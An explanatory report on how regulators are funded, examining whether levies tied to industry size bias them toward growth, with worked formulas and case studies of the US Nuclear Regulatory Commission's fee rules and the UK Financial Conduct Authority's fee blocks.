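# Regulators whose budgets grow with the industry they oversee

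## How regulators are paid, and when their income depends on the size of an industry

A regulator is a body that writes or enforces binding rules for an industry. Taxpayers sometimes fund it, but often the firms it supervises do, through a compulsory charge called a levy. Some levies bring in more money when the industry grows, which gives the regulators they fund a stake in growth, meaning a financial interest in the industry becoming or staying large. Officials at these regulators may hesitate to adopt a rule that would shrink the industry, though it is harder to establish whether they do. The answer matters for both existing and proposed regulators, since an international agency for artificial intelligence could well be funded by a levy on AI companies.

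Regulators are commonly funded by fees. The OECD's *Financial resources*, a chapter that draws on a 2021 survey of regulators in sectors such as energy, water and transport, found that half were funded by fees alone, 28% by the national budget alone and 22% by a mixture of the two. The sample was modest, with replies from 57 regulators in 31 countries, and the OECD's members are mostly wealthy countries.

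### Where the money comes from, and who controls it

Regulators have five main kinds of income, and many combine several. An appropriation is money that a legislature votes to an agency for a set period, usually a year. A firm pays a fee for a particular service, such as a decision on a licence, when it requests one. Every firm in the industry pays an annual levy, whether or not it has requested anything. The other two kinds are fines on firms that broke the rules and investment income from reserves. The Academy for Educational Development's *Fiscal Autonomy Review* (2013) counts seven common mechanisms, mostly because it splits charges on firms more finely (a flat sum per company, a one-off licence fee based on a newcomer's assets, a recurring fee based on sales).

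Readers can therefore infer very little about a regulator's incentives from the label "industry-funded". They also need to know who sets the total funding, what tariff base is used to divide it among firms, who keeps any surplus, and who can cut off the money.

Whoever pays for a regulator often does not set its budget. Congress sets the budgets of two US financial regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, while the others set their own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators* (2017). The law firm Orrick's *CRS report on CFPB budget and funding structure receives update* (2025) lists the same two exceptions. Although Congress sets the SEC's budget, the SEC covers it with fees collected from the market. Ireland's energy and water regulator, by contrast, sets its own budget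 each year without parliament's approval and recovers the money from the firms it regulates. Among fee-funded regulators in the OECD survey, 43% set the fee level themselves, 45% propose it to a legislature or ministry, and 12% have no direct part in the decision.

The tariff base is the measure of firm size used to calculate a levy, such as income, assets, users or, for AI companies, compute (the processing power they use). Until the end of 2021, a surcharge on each unit of electricity and gas that customers consumed funded Belgium's energy regulator. With a flat fee per company, the regulator's income would have depended on the number of firms and not on their size. Where firms differ too much for one measure, a regulator can sort them into fee blocks, as the UK's Financial Conduct Authority does. Each block is a group of firms doing similar business that together pay one share of the budget.

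A surplus arises when charges bring in more than the regulator may spend. In the OECD survey, 11% of regulators could carry unspent money forward freely and another 49% could do so under conditions. Latvia has an unusually explicit rule for its utilities commission. The law fixes the fee, and any revenue above the budget approved by parliament goes into a treasury account for later years. Once that account exceeds 25% of fee revenue, the rest returns to the firms as a deduction. For 38% of fee-funded regulators, the money can also be used for other purposes, usually the central government's budget. In that case, part of the financial benefit of industry growth goes to the finance ministry instead of the regulator.

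Nine in ten regulators get their budgets one year at a time, and the OECD calls the budget decision a "pinch-point" where outsiders can most easily press a regulator. An agency funded outside the annual cycle is safer from having its money cut off, but not fully protected. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency, draws its money from the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement as constitutional in 2024, but the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still change it.

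### Two formulas

Call the regulator's yearly budget *B*, the size of the industry *Y* (in whatever tariff base applies) and the rate of the levy *t*. A fixed-rate levy charges a set rate on revenue, trades or assets, so the regulator's income follows from the industry's size:

B = tY

Under a fixed-total levy someone decides the budget first and then divides it among the firms. Now the rate is the result:

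t = B/Y

In a hypothetical industry with sales of $10 billion and a regulator that costs $20 million a year, both designs start with a rate of 0.2% of sales. They give different results once the industry changes size.

| | Industry sales | Fixed-rate levy of 0.2%: regulator's income | Fixed-total levy of $20 million: rate on sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $10 billion | $20 million | 0.2% |
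| The industry doubles | $20 billion | $40 million | 0.1% |
| A firm with half the original sales leaves | $5 billion | $10 million | 0.4% |

A regulator that charges fees at a fixed rate earns more as the industry grows. If the fees must instead add up to a fixed total, growth lowers the rate firms pay and the regulator's income stays the same. FINRA, the private body that oversees US broker-dealers, is closer to the fixed-rate design because much of its income comes from charges on its members' revenues and trades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is closer to the fixed-total design because it has to recover most of the budget that Congress sets through fees.

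The two formulas are algebraically the same equation. They differ in which quantity is fixed in advance, and for how long. Most fee-funded regulators in the OECD survey revise their fees yearly, but 22% do so at irregular intervals. Between revisions, even a levy meant only to cover the cost of regulating firms behaves like a fixed rate. Under Latvia's hybrid rule, money comes in at a fixed rate and is spent under a fixed total.

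Even when the total is fixed, a regulator's budget is informally linked to the industry's growth. Once the invented industry has doubled, its regulator could ask for $40 million and the firms would still pay 0.2%. Because nobody's rate goes up, the request meets less resistance than it would in a stagnant industry. The request may also be justified, since a larger industry usually takes more supervising. But the regulator has to ask for the increase, and somebody outside it can refuse, provided the regulator does not set its own total.

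### Capture and the larger budget

Two bodies of theory address how officials respond to such incentives. One concerns regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to put the interests of the firms it regulates ahead of the public's. Work on capture usually starts from a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler, *The theory of economic regulation*, which argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry can use the state's power to coerce to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes or fix prices. The gains go to a few firms that know what they stand to win, while the costs are spread across a public whose members each lose too little to find out. ProMarket (2021) traces the point about small groups to the economist Mancur Olson, who studied why they organise more easily than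 large ones.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where rail hauls were long, so that trucks threatened the railways less. These factors accounted for about half the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter of the variation for six-wheel trucks. His second test, on when states began to license occupations, gave weaker results, which he described as not robust. A later ProMarket essay lists overclaiming as the article's leading weakness, with the famous sentence as the main example. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in Stigler's article.

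In Stigler's account, firms give political parties votes and resources such as campaign contributions in return for favorable regulation, and the regulator's own budget plays no part. His theory therefore predicts capture as readily when a regulator is funded by appropriations as when it is funded by a levy, and perhaps more readily, because the parties that receive the contributions also vote on the appropriations.

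Sam Peltzman, also at Chicago, turned the argument into a formal model. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, has the regulator choose a price *p* to win as much political support *M* as possible. Support rises with the producers' profit π and falls with the price that consumers pay. Profit in turn depends on price, π = f(p, c), where *c* stands for costs. The best choice satisfies

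M<sub>π</sub> = −M<sub>p</sub> / f<sub>p</sub>

where each subscript marks the effect of a small change in that variable. In words, the support from one more dollar of profit has to equal the support from a price cut that costs producers one dollar. It follows that the price stays below the one that would maximise profit, and that no single group gets everything. Peltzman also drew out what happens over the business cycle. He expected regulation to lean towards producers in depressions and towards consumers in expansions.

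In Peltzman's model, a regulator benefits from industry growth even without a levy. When demand rises or costs fall, there is more surplus to share out, and the regulator gains support by sharing it. Peltzman took that support to include easier treatment from the legislature's budget committees.

The other body of theory concerns officials and their budgets. Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, assumed that officials maximise the total budget of their bureau. He reasoned that almost everything an official might want rises with the budget, including salary, perquisites, reputation, power, patronage, and the ease of making changes in the public interest, so even an official with no interest in money would want a larger budget.

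In Niskanen's model, a bureau offers its funder a total output for a total budget, which the funder can only accept or refuse. Suppose the *Q*th unit of output is worth 200 − Q to the public. The funder will then pay at most 200Q − Q²/2 for Q units. If producing them costs 75Q + Q²/4, the bureau expands until its budget just covers its costs, at about 167 units and a budget of 19,444. A competitive industry facing the same conditions would stop at 100 units and take in 10,000. Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, objected that this holds only if the bureau can extract the full value of every unit from its funder, which is a strong assumption about legislators.

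A second obstacle to applying the model to levies is that Niskanen's bureaus, as Miller and Moe describe them, typically receive lump sums from a legislature. A regulator on a fixed-rate levy bargains with nobody over output, and its income is tY however many inspections it carries out. Its officials may have the motive Niskanen describes, the desire for a larger budget, but they can't pursue it in the way his model assumes. An official who wants a larger budget will argue for more regulation if a legislature funds the regulator, do more chargeable work if service fees fund it, and hope for a larger industry if a fixed-rate levy funds it.

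### The biases that industry money could cause

The most direct effect is a preference for growth. For the invented regulator with the 0.2% levy, a safety rule that cut industry sales by 5% would also cut its own income by 5%, or $1 million a year. If its total income were fixed, the rule would cost it nothing. How much this would sway officials depends partly on how far ahead they look. A reactor accident or a banking crash can shrink an industry far more than a rule does, so officials who looked twenty years ahead might protect the regulator's income by being strict, but few stay in post that long.

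A regulator's incentive to keep fee-paying firms in its jurisdiction is separate from its incentive to see the industry grow, because a firm can leave without the world industry shrinking. In the last row of the table, the regulator that charges a fixed rate loses half its income when the large firm leaves. Collecting a fixed total does not wholly remove the problem, because the remaining firms' rate rises from 0.2% to 0.4%, which gives them good reason to complain about whatever drove the large firm out. US banks can also change supervisor without leaving the country, and the old supervisor then loses their fees.

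Leniency towards the largest payer grows with payer concentration, the share of a regulator's income that comes from its few largest payers. In the example, one firm supplies $10 million of the regulator's $20 million. The regulator would be biased against measures that shrink, close or expel that firm, but hardly against breaking it up, since its successors would keep paying on the same sales. Regulation can itself raise concentration. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman later pointed out that large established firms bear the fixed costs of rules more easily, and that many smaller US banks closed or sold up under the rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Regulators may also have to collect overdue payments from the firms they supervise. When Albanian water utilities fail to pay, their regulator meets the management to agree terms for the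 arrears, and goes to court only if that fails. The OECD presents this as good practice, and nothing suggests that the regulator makes regulatory concessions in return, but while it is owed money it has a financial reason to keep the utility solvent.

Fees for particular services give regulators the opposite incentive, to regulate more. A regulator that bills by the hour or by the application gains from longer reviews, extra permits and requirements that generate further filings. About a fifth of the fee-funded regulators in the OECD survey charge for specific activities. If someone else caps the total a regulator can collect, the gain disappears, because an extra hour billed to one firm only lowers what the others owe.

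Most of these biases need no lobbying, so some definitions of capture exclude them. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a case as capture only if the outcome is against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. It lists 15 mechanisms of influence, and *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27. A regulator that went easy on an industry purely to protect its own revenue would not meet the first paper's definition, even if the public were harmed just as much. Rules on lobbying and on officials taking industry jobs would do little to prevent that kind of leniency.

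### The case for charging the industry

The usual alternative to a levy is an appropriation, but as Stigler's account shows, the industry lobbies the legislators who vote on it. Those legislators can underfund a regulator without repealing any of its rules, and Wei and colleagues list an agency that lacks the funds to enforce policy as one possible outcome of capture.

The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) had the main drawbacks of both industry funding and congressional appropriation. It charged its costs to the only two firms it supervised, the US mortgage giants Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but Congress still had to release the money every year. In September 2004 a Senate committee approved $51.21 million for the agency in a bill that it was using to press the White House to appoint a new director, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Senate Bill Could Force Administration's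 Hand on Nomination of OFHEO Director* (2004). OFHEO was then investigating both firms' accounts. The bill added $7.5 million for that work but reserved 60% of the whole budget for audit staff and audit support, and OFHEO protested that this could harm its other duties, as National Mortgage News' *OFHEO questions funding restrictions* reported. The agency repeatedly asked to leave the appropriations process but met stiff resistance even with the administration's backing, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *OFHEO Facing Opposition in Bid to be Removed From Appropriations Process*. Bills before Congress in 2005, summarised by the Congressional Research Service (2005), proposed a successor whose charges on the firms would be exempt from that process. The case shows that a legislature can steer a regulator through its budget even when the industry supplies all the money. It doesn't prove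 that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac asked for the restrictions, and a demand for more auditors during an accounting scandal is not obviously a favour to them.

Fairness also matters, because if general taxation pays for supervision, people who never use an industry's products subsidise the cost of keeping it safe, on top of the losses they may bear when it fails. A levy adds the cost of supervision to the product's price, but not the cost of the damage the industry could do. In the example, the levy is 0.2% of sales, which may be tiny compared with that damage.

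There is little evidence on which source of income keeps regulators better funded. In the OECD survey, 35% of transport regulators reported too little money over the previous five years, compared with 8% of energy regulators. The gap may reflect transport regulators' greater reliance on the national budget, or it may reflect the pandemic, which had cut rail and air travel by the time the survey went out in January 2021. Regulators funded by a mixture of fees and public money were the most likely to report a shortage, at 41%, but the OECD warns against inferring a cause from this figure.

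The biases described above count against these arguments for levies, as does the fact that a levy can free a regulator from a legislature's scrutiny as well as its pressure. The OECD advises that regulators should not set their own cost-recovery fees without arm's-length oversight. Stigler would have expected less from either levies or appropriations, because he thought that the only way to get a different commission was to change its political support and to reward commissioners on some basis other than their services to the industry. Neither form of funding changes that support, and a fixed-rate levy also gives the regulator a financial reason to want the industry to grow.

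## The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission: recovering the budget from licensees

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear power in the United States, along with fuel plants, research reactors, and the hospitals and companies that use radioactive material. Its licensees pay most of its costs through a levy whose total is nearly fixed, which should give the regulator little stake in the industry's growth. Some critics still complain that billing applicants by the hour rewards slow reviews, while others complain that an agency dependent on its licensees will soften its safety decisions to suit them.

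### From a third of the budget to nearly all of it

The NRC charges applicants and licensees service fees for work that benefits them individually, such as licence reviews and inspections. It bills these fees under a 1952 law that covers federal agencies generally. Most licensees also owe an annual fee, a levy that pays for work without a single beneficiary, such as writing rules and guidance.

Annual fees began in fiscal 1987 (which started in October 1986), when Congress required the NRC to recover 33% of its budget. Congress raised the share to at least 45% for fiscal 1988 and 1989, and then, in the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990, to about 100% from fiscal 1991, after subtracting certain items. In 2000 it voted to lower the share by two percentage points a year, to 90% in fiscal 2005, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The target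 was still about 90% in fiscal 2014, according to the NRC's *Revision of Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2014*.

The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which became law in January 2019, has governed the NRC's fees since fiscal 2021. The act, codified in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, requires the NRC to collect roughly its whole budget each year, less a list of excluded activities. It also limits overheads to 28% of the budget request from fiscal 2025. The clause most valuable to reactor owners caps the annual fee for an operating reactor at the fiscal 2015 fee, adjusted for inflation. Both the recovery target and the cap apply "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves the NRC some room if they conflict.

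In July 2024 the ADVANCE Act (Accelerating Deployment of Versatile, Advanced Nuclear for Clean Energy) amended this law. It halved the hourly charge for companies seeking approval of advanced reactors, broadly those with newer designs than the reactors now running, and lengthened the list of exclusions. Both changes took effect in October 2025.

### The 2026 fee, step by step

Congress passed the NRC's fiscal 2026 budget in January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, and the NRC published the matching fee rule in June. The table shows the steps from the budget to the fee for a single reactor.

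| $ million, fiscal 2026 | Whole agency | Operating reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Budget from Congress | 971.5 | |
| Less excluded activities | −152.6 | |
| Costs to recover | 818.9 | 682.4 |
| Less expected service fees | −188.2 | −158.6 |
| Shared costs and billing adjustments | −0.1 | +3.8 |
| Annual fees to collect | 630.6 | 527.6 |
| Divided among 95 reactors | | 5.554 each |

"About 100 percent" therefore means 100% of what remains after the exclusions, or 84% of the budget. Taxpayers cover the other 16%. Some of the excluded money pays for work that licensees did not request, such as general homeland security ($14.4 million). Some covers costs that would otherwise fall on particular payers, including non-profit educational institutions ($13.7 million) and small businesses ($10.4 million). Another $19.2 million pays for preparing rules for advanced reactors.

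The NRC charges service fees for most of its review time, at a professional hourly rate of $337. It calculates the rate by dividing $788.9 million by the number of hours its review and inspection staff are expected to work in a year. The $788.9 million covers those employees' salaries, the cost of supporting them, and the agency's general overheads. The staff fill the equivalent of 1,582 full-time posts, each with 1,481 productive hours a year after leave, training and administration, for a total of about 2.34 million hours. More than half of the $337 is support and overhead.

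The rate was $318 a year earlier. It rose by almost 6% even though the costs it covers fell by 3%, because the number of direct staff fell faster. The calculation included about 121 fewer posts, mainly because of a federal resignation programme and other voluntary departures. An agency that loses reviewers but keeps its buildings and computer systems has to spread those costs over fewer hours.

The NRC then splits what is left among classes of licensee, which work much like the fee blocks mentioned earlier. Operating reactors must supply $527.6 million, about 84% of all annual fees. Each of the 95 reactors pays $5,554,000 of this, plus $325,000 towards regulating spent fuel storage and reactor decommissioning, for a total of $5,879,000. The tariff base is the number of reactors, so a small reactor pays as much as a large one, and a plant's fee doesn't change if it sells more electricity.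 The NRC has a sliding scale for small modular reactors, based on their thermal power, but none is operating yet.

How concentrated the NRC's payers are depends on how they are counted. One class of licensee provides most of the NRC's income, but each reactor supplies only about 0.7% of the fees. A company that owns several reactors pays for each one.

### What a new application or a closure changes

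The calculation for reactors reduces to one line:

F = (R − S) / N

Here *F* is the annual fee per reactor, and *R* is the budgeted cost of regulating reactors, which is $686.2 million including the small shared items. *S* is the $158.6 million in service fees the NRC expects from reactor licensees, and *N* is the number of reactors.

If reviewing a new application takes 20,000 staff hours in a year, at $337 an hour, *S* rises by $6.7 million and the annual fee for each of the 95 reactors falls by about $71,000. *R* stays at the level Congress set. The NRC therefore has more work but no more money, and until the next budget it has to take reviewers from other tasks.

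Industry growth can still increase the budget informally, through Congress. The NRC's annual request must identify the spending it expects applications to require, so more applications support a larger request. The budget rose by $27.4 million in fiscal 2026, which the agency attributes mainly to advanced reactor work and construction costs for an office relocation.

Staffing is subject to political decisions too. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), which directed the NRC to cut staff but allowed some functions, including the licensing of new reactors, to grow. The NRC's direct staff shrank the following year, although its budget and expected licensing work both increased. Some of the fall is a reclassification, because the ADVANCE Act moved international work out of the hourly rate, and most of the people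 who left did so voluntarily. Even so, it is hard to explain the NRC's headcount by its fee income.

When a reactor closes, fewer operating reactors share the annual fees. The owner of a shut reactor with spent fuel on site owes only the $325,000, and the owners of the remaining reactors make up the missing $5.55 million, or about $59,000 per reactor. In 2026 the Palisades plant returned to the operating class, which raised the count from 94 to 95 and lowered each reactor's share. Two more shut plants, Crane and Duane Arnold, are candidates for restart. The figures below simplify by holding the $527.6 million constant, although closed reactors need less supervision and also stop generating service fees.

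| Operating reactors | Annual fee per reactor |
|---|---|
| 97 | $5.44 million |
| 95 (actual) | $5.55 million |
| 85 | $6.21 million |
| 81 | $6.51 million |
| 80 | $6.60 million |

The cap on each reactor's annual fee is $6.537 million for 2026. Fourteen closures would leave the fee just under the cap, and a fifteenth would push it over. The NRC could then collect at most the cap multiplied by the number of reactors in annual reactor fees, and every further closure would cost it about $6.5 million unless Congress excused the shortfall or voted public money to fill it. Congress added the cap to protect the remaining owners from a spiral of rising fees. In a shrinking industry, it would also give the NRC a reason to keep reactors open, which the uncapped formula does not. The problem is remote for now because the fee is almost $1 million below the cap, and the planned restarts make it more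 remote.

### Does hourly billing reward slow reviews?

Trump's order made the first complaint most strongly, blaming "prolonged timelines that maximize fees" for throttling nuclear power. It also noted that only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. The order contains no evidence that the billing method caused this, and high construction costs or weak demand for new plants could also explain it.

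The formula counts against the complaint, because extra billing only raises *S* and leaves the NRC's total unchanged. The 2026 figures partly support this. The NRC expected service fees from the reactor class to fall by $15.5 million, partly because its staff had cut the hours needed to renew a licence and partly because it had finished reviewing a small reactor design from the company NuScale. A government shutdown also reduced billing. The budget for regulating reactors still rose. The NRC was under heavy political pressure to speed up, so this one year is weak evidence of what its staff would do without that pressure, but it shows that the NRC can bill fewer hours without losing money.

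Existing reactor owners covered the lost $15.5 million, which came to about $163,000 per reactor out of a total annual fee increase of $235,000. If anyone has a financial interest in long reviews of new designs, it is these owners, because their annual fees fall as applicants' bills rise. But they also file their own applications, for renewals and power increases, so their interest is mixed.

The NRC has little financial reason to review applications quickly, even though it isn't rewarded for each hour it bills. The applicant pays for every additional hour, so delay costs the agency nothing. Long reviews also make it easier to justify a large budget request the following year.

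Congress and the president have responded with different remedies. Under the ADVANCE Act, Congress reduced the hourly rate for advanced reactor applicants so that it covers only the direct salaries of reactor safety staff. Dividing $282.8 million in salaries by about 1.83 million hours gives a rate of $154, less than half the standard one. The support and overhead costs that these applicants no longer pay ($19.4 million in 2026) are excluded from the amount the NRC must recover through fees, so taxpayers bear them instead of existing licensees. Companies still preparing an application also get the reduced rate, until September 2030.

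Trump's order sought to limit the number of hours that the NRC bills. It required the NRC to set binding deadlines, including 18 months for a decision on building and operating a new reactor, and to enforce them by capping what it could recover in hourly fees. The NRC introduced the caps first, for applications that it accepts from October 2026, and left the deadlines to a later rule. For a combined licence (permission to build and operate a reactor) that relies on no earlier approvals, the cap is $30.1 million, or $14.6 million for an advanced reactor. The cap for renewing a reactor's licence is $5.4 million.

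Each of these caps is an estimate of staff hours multiplied by the hourly rate, plus contractors' costs. Because the same licence has two caps based on two different rates, both the hours and the contractors' costs can be calculated. The combined licence caps differ by $15.6 million and the rates by $183 an hour, which implies 85,000 hours of staff time, or about 57 people working for a year, and $1.5 million for contractors.

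The NRC can also set a lower cap after seeing a particular application. It can raise a cap only for what the rule calls "applicant failure", meaning something that a diligent applicant could control, that the NRC did not cause, and that will lead to substantial delay or significant extra work. If a review exceeds its cap for any other reason, the NRC has promised to finish it without charging anyone for the excess, through either service fees or annual fees.

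The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that promotes new nuclear energy, supported the ADVANCE Act's discount, but its *Public Comment on NRC's Fee Schedules* (2026) asked the NRC to drop the caps on service fees. It argued that none of the statutes governing the fees authorises such a cap, and that an executive order cannot supply the missing authority. Congress paid for the discount by adding exclusions, but it has not voted money for costs above the caps. The Alliance also warned that staff might reject a difficult application rather than risk exceeding its cap, and that each side would have a reason to blame the other, since the cap changes only when the applicant is at fault.

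In reply, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission pointed to the phrase "to the maximum extent practicable" and to its power to designate costs as fee relief, which would leave taxpayers to cover an overrun. It called overruns unlikely and argued that caps would push staff to find the important safety issues early. The legal question depends on how broadly a court reads those statutory phrases, and it could reasonably rule either way.

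The Alliance warned that staff would fear penalties under the Antideficiency Act, which forbids federal employees to spend money that Congress has not appropriated. This looks weaker than the rest of its case about behaviour, because the NRC's authority to spend comes from its appropriation and not from the applicant's bill. A review can therefore exceed its fee cap without overspending the budget. But an overrun does use up staff time that other reviews need, and it leaves a visible failure on the record of whoever managed it. A reviewer with an unanswered safety question and few billable hours left would be under pressure to let the question go. Hourly billing puts no such pressure on reviewers. Under the rule, the caps take effect only on 1 October 2026, so evidence of how strong this pressure is will take time to appear.

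### Does dependence on licensees soften safety decisions?

The best-known test case is Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In August 2001 the NRC asked owners of similar plants to look for cracks in the nozzles that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. A badly cracked nozzle could shoot out and let the cooling water escape. The NRC set a target date of 31 December 2001 for the most susceptible plants, but an owner could make a safety case for waiting. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to keep the plant running until the end of March 2002. According to NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, inspectors had by then found such cracks at every other American plant of the same kind.

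NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor by the end of December and sent it to the commissioners on 21 November. Eight days later the director of the NRC's reactor regulation office accepted a compromise that let the plant run until 16 February with extra precautions. When FirstEnergy inspected the reactor, it unexpectedly found that corrosion had eaten a cavity into the steel lid, which the GAO (2004), the audit office of Congress, described as pineapple-sized. The GAO considered it the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

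The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, reported on the decision in December 2002 and made five findings. The main one was that a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the delay. This fitted one of the NRC's own performance goals, reducing unnecessary regulatory burden, but it went against the purpose of the inspections. The Inspector General also found that:

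- the December date had no scientific basis, which left staff struggling to defend it;
- the NRC appeared to demand absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant;
- the director said he had never meant to issue the order because he lacked the legal grounds, although none of the colleagues who approved it had raised that doubt;
- the staff neither fully understood FirstEnergy's precautions nor wrote down why they accepted them.

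The commissioners rejected nearly all of it. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, their chairman, Richard Meserve (2003), conceded only the poor documentation and the initial misunderstanding of the precautions. He stressed that the expert staff had agreed unanimously that running the plant until 16 February raised no significant safety concern, and that the nozzle cracks, once inspected, were within the range the staff had predicted. He argued that nobody at the NRC had known about the corrosion, so it was unfair to judge the decision by it.

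His defence is fairly strong on the cracks but less convincing on the burden of proof. Staff had been ready to close the plant, but the argument then shifted to whether they could show that one date was more dangerous than another. The corrosion also shows the risk of delay when inspectors do not yet know what they will find.

Fees do not appear in any of the five findings, and a fee motive for the decision is hard to find. Licensees were then paying about 96% of the recoverable budget, so the NRC did depend on them as a group. But a reactor with an operating licence is charged the annual fee whether or not it is running. If the rule worked in 2001 as it does now, Davis-Besse owed the same amount whether it shut down in December or February. Had the plant closed for good, the other owners would have paid slightly more and the NRC's budget would have stayed the same. If the Inspector General's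 account is right, the NRC gave weight to a licensee's finances because its goals called for it, and an agency funded entirely by taxes could have adopted the same goals.

Fees may also matter indirectly, because companies that pay for their regulator have a reason to want it small, whatever they think of its rules. Several commenters on the 2026 fees objected to the size of the NRC's budget, and several asked the agency to lower the fees by using unspent money from earlier years. The NRC answered that only Congress could direct that. A company that wants lower fees therefore has to lobby Congress, which also decides how many inspectors the NRC can afford.

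The government also presses the NRC to favour the industry's growth, regardless of the fee formula. In the ADVANCE Act, Congress instructed the NRC not to "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy. Trump's order added that the NRC's mission includes facilitating nuclear power while ensuring safety, and set a national target of quadrupling nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050.

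## The UK Financial Conduct Authority: dividing a fixed budget among groups of firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms in the UK treat their customers and behave in markets. It oversees global banks, small advice firms and sellers of funeral plans. Like the NRC, it collects a nearly fixed total from the firms it regulates, but it sets that total itself and divides it among dozens of kinds of business, none of which pays more than 14%. Growth in the industry brings it no extra money. But since 2023 Parliament has required it to promote growth, so the FCA is a good place to look for a growth bias unrelated to a regulator's income.

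### From budget to invoice

The FCA calls its budget the annual funding requirement. For the year from April 2026 to March 2027 it is £788.9 million, as the FCA (2026) confirmed in its July policy statement on fees. Regular work accounts for £754.8 million, 1% more than the year before, and the rest pays for temporary projects such as new rules for cryptoassets. Deducting £72.4 million of retained fines leaves £716.5 million for the FCA to collect.

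The FCA starts work on its fees about six months before the financial year, according to its *How we decide rates for annual fees*. In October and November it consults on changes to its methods, such as a charge for a new kind of firm. Most firms then measure their business as it stood on 31 December, or over the financial year that ended by then, and the FCA collects the figures by March. Late that month it publishes its budget and draft rates. In 2026 firms had until 30 April to comment. The FCA's board made the final rules on 25 June, and they took effect on 2 July, three months into the year they cover.

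The FCA bases its draft rates on estimates of firms' business and revises the rates once it has fuller figures. In March 2026 it expected general insurers' premiums to total £91.3 billion and proposed to charge £347 per £1 million of premiums. The final total was £98.9 billion, so the FCA lowered the rate to £321. The general insurers' share of the budget stayed at £35.3 million.

No minister or legislator has to approve the FCA's total budget. The legal instrument for the 2026/27 fees records ministers' consent for three levies that the FCA collects for the government, which pay for money guidance, debt advice and action against illegal lenders. The FCA's own fees needed only an order of its board. The Treasury receives an annual report on how the FCA has spent its money, which also goes before Parliament. The Chancellor can send recommendations on economic policy that the FCA must consider,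 and Parliament can amend the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which gives the FCA its power to charge fees. These constraints are much looser than an annual vote in Congress.

Firms cannot veto the total budget either. After the 2026 consultation, which drew nine responses, the FCA stopped charging insurance brokers for a project on financial advice that did not concern them. It also cut the fee increase for firms that sell through representatives from 4.4% to 0.6%. Other firms paid the difference, and the budget stayed at £788.9 million. In 2014 almost everyone who commented on the main fees objected to a 3.3% budget increase, but the FCA went ahead with it unchanged.

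### What the FCA measures in each block

A firm's fee blocks depend on the activities the FCA permits it to carry out, so a firm with several lines of business can belong to several blocks. The FCA Handbook's *FEES 4 Annex 1A FCA activity groups, tariff bases and valuation dates* defines each block's tariff base in detail. The table covers eight of the blocks for 2026/27.

| Fee block | Tariff base | Share of budget | Rate |
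|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and other deposit takers | Broadly, deposits held in the UK | £102.7m | £16.09 to £26.55 per £1m |
| Life insurers | Premiums (60% of the charge) and estimated liabilities to policyholders (40%) | £59.6m | £194.30 per £1m of premiums; £13.68 per £1m of liabilities |
| Portfolio managers | Funds under management | £61.5m | £4.51 per £1m |
| Firms trading on their own account | Number of traders | £70.5m | £8,923 per trader |
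| Mortgage lenders and administrators | Mortgages granted and, at a lower weight, administered | £24.3m | £3.81 per mortgage |
| Investment advisers, arrangers, dealers and brokers | Annual income | £107.2m | £2.70 per £1,000 |
| Mortgage sales and advice | Annual income | £23.8m | £11.56 per £1,000 |
| General insurance sales | Annual income | £39.3m | £1.51 per £1,000 |

The tariff base determines what counts as growth. Funds under management rise with share prices, even if the managers win no new clients. They rose by 10.8% in the latest year, and the FCA lowered the portfolio managers' rate by 6.4%. A regulator with a fixed rate would have received a windfall from the stock market. When the base is the number of traders, a firm that trades heavily through software with few staff pays little. The number of traders fell by 1.9%, and the FCA raised the rate per trader by 3.2%.

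### One advice firm's fee, and what happens if its industry doubles

The FCA applies the fixed-total formula to each block separately, as the FCA's *How we calculate annual fees* sets out. Advisers pay nothing extra on their first £100,000 of income. For a firm with annual income of *y* thousand pounds, above that threshold, the main fee in pounds is

2,200 + 2.697 × (y − 100)

The £2,200 is a minimum fee that most authorised firms pay once, however many blocks they are in. A firm with income of £200,000 owes this plus a variable fee of £269.70. The FCA adds a surcharge of 10.094% of the variable fee, or £27.22, for supervising firms whose financial soundness no other regulator checks. The total is £2,497, or about 1.2% of the firm's income, before a small rebate from fines. A firm with income of £20 million owes £61,288, or 0.3% of its income, because the minimum fee is a much smaller share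 of its bill.

Dividing the block's £107.2 million by the rate of £2.697 per £1,000 gives about £39.7 billion of chargeable income. If every firm's income doubled, chargeable income would rise to roughly £80 billion, and the rate would fall to about £1.34. It would fall by slightly more than half because each firm's exemption would stay at £100,000.

| | Fee now | Fee after every firm's income doubles |
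|---|---|---|
| Firm with income of £200,000 | £2,497 | £2,643 |
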